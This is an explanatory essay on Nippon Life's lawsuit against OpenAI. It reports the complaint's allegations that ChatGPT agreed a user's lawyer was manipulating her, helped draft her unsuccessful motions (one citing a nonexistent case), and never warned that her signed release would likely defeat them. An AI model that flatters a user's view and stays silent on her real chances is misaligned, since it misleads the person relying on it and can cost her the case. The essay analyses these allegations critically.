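In its suit against OpenAI over Graciela Dela Torre's settled disability claim, the insurer describes what could happen when an assistant takes a user's side. The insurer wasn't part of the conversations, and the case was still pending in October 2026.

Nippon Life (2026) alleges that Dela Torre uploaded her lawyer's reply about the release to ChatGPT in January 2025 and asked whether he was gaslighting her. According to the complaint, ChatGPT responded that his reply dismissed her perspective and was a form of emotional manipulation. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case. The court denied the motion three weeks after she filed it, and the judge wrote that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

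According to the complaint, she then filed 21 more motions in that case and dozens of papers in a second lawsuit, all with ChatGPT's help. One filing cited a case that doesn't exist. *Nippon Life Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Engaged in Unauthorized Practice of Law* reports that the insurer wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

If the allegations are true, ChatGPT encouraged Dela Torre even though it had the lawyer's letter and her description of the settlement. But both her question and the alleged answer were about the lawyer's tone. Nippon's account of these exchanges includes no estimate of her chances. An assistant could have agreed that the letter was cold and still told her that a signed release would probably defeat her motion.

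OpenAI asked the court in May 2026 to end the suit, arguing that Nippon should direct its complaint at people who misuse ChatGPT (Law360, *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al*, 2026). According to Kalish, OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT predicts words and can't have the knowledge or intent that some of the claims require. Nippon replied that OpenAI is responsible for its product and knew what Dela Torre was doing because it monitors chats.

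### What OpenAI's terms cover

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI changed its terms on 29 October 2025 to prohibit people from using ChatGPT to provide tailored legal advice. Nippon says the earlier terms didn't prohibit users from getting legal advice or drafting court papers with ChatGPT. The change came nine months after Dela Torre filed her motion.

As Nippon describes it, the new term restricts what users do and doesn't set a standard for ChatGPT's answers. It also fits awkwardly with OpenAI's argument in court, quoted by Kalish, that ChatGPT is a helpful tool that "advances access to justice". People without lawyers mostly need help with their own cases, and any useful statement of their odds has to account for the facts of those cases.

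A restriction on tailored advice can conflict with a commitment to candour. Suppose a user who has signed a release asks an assistant to draft a motion. If the assistant drafts it but won't comment on the release, because that would be tailored advice, it has followed the restriction but hasn't told her that the release could defeat her claim, which might have stopped her from filing.
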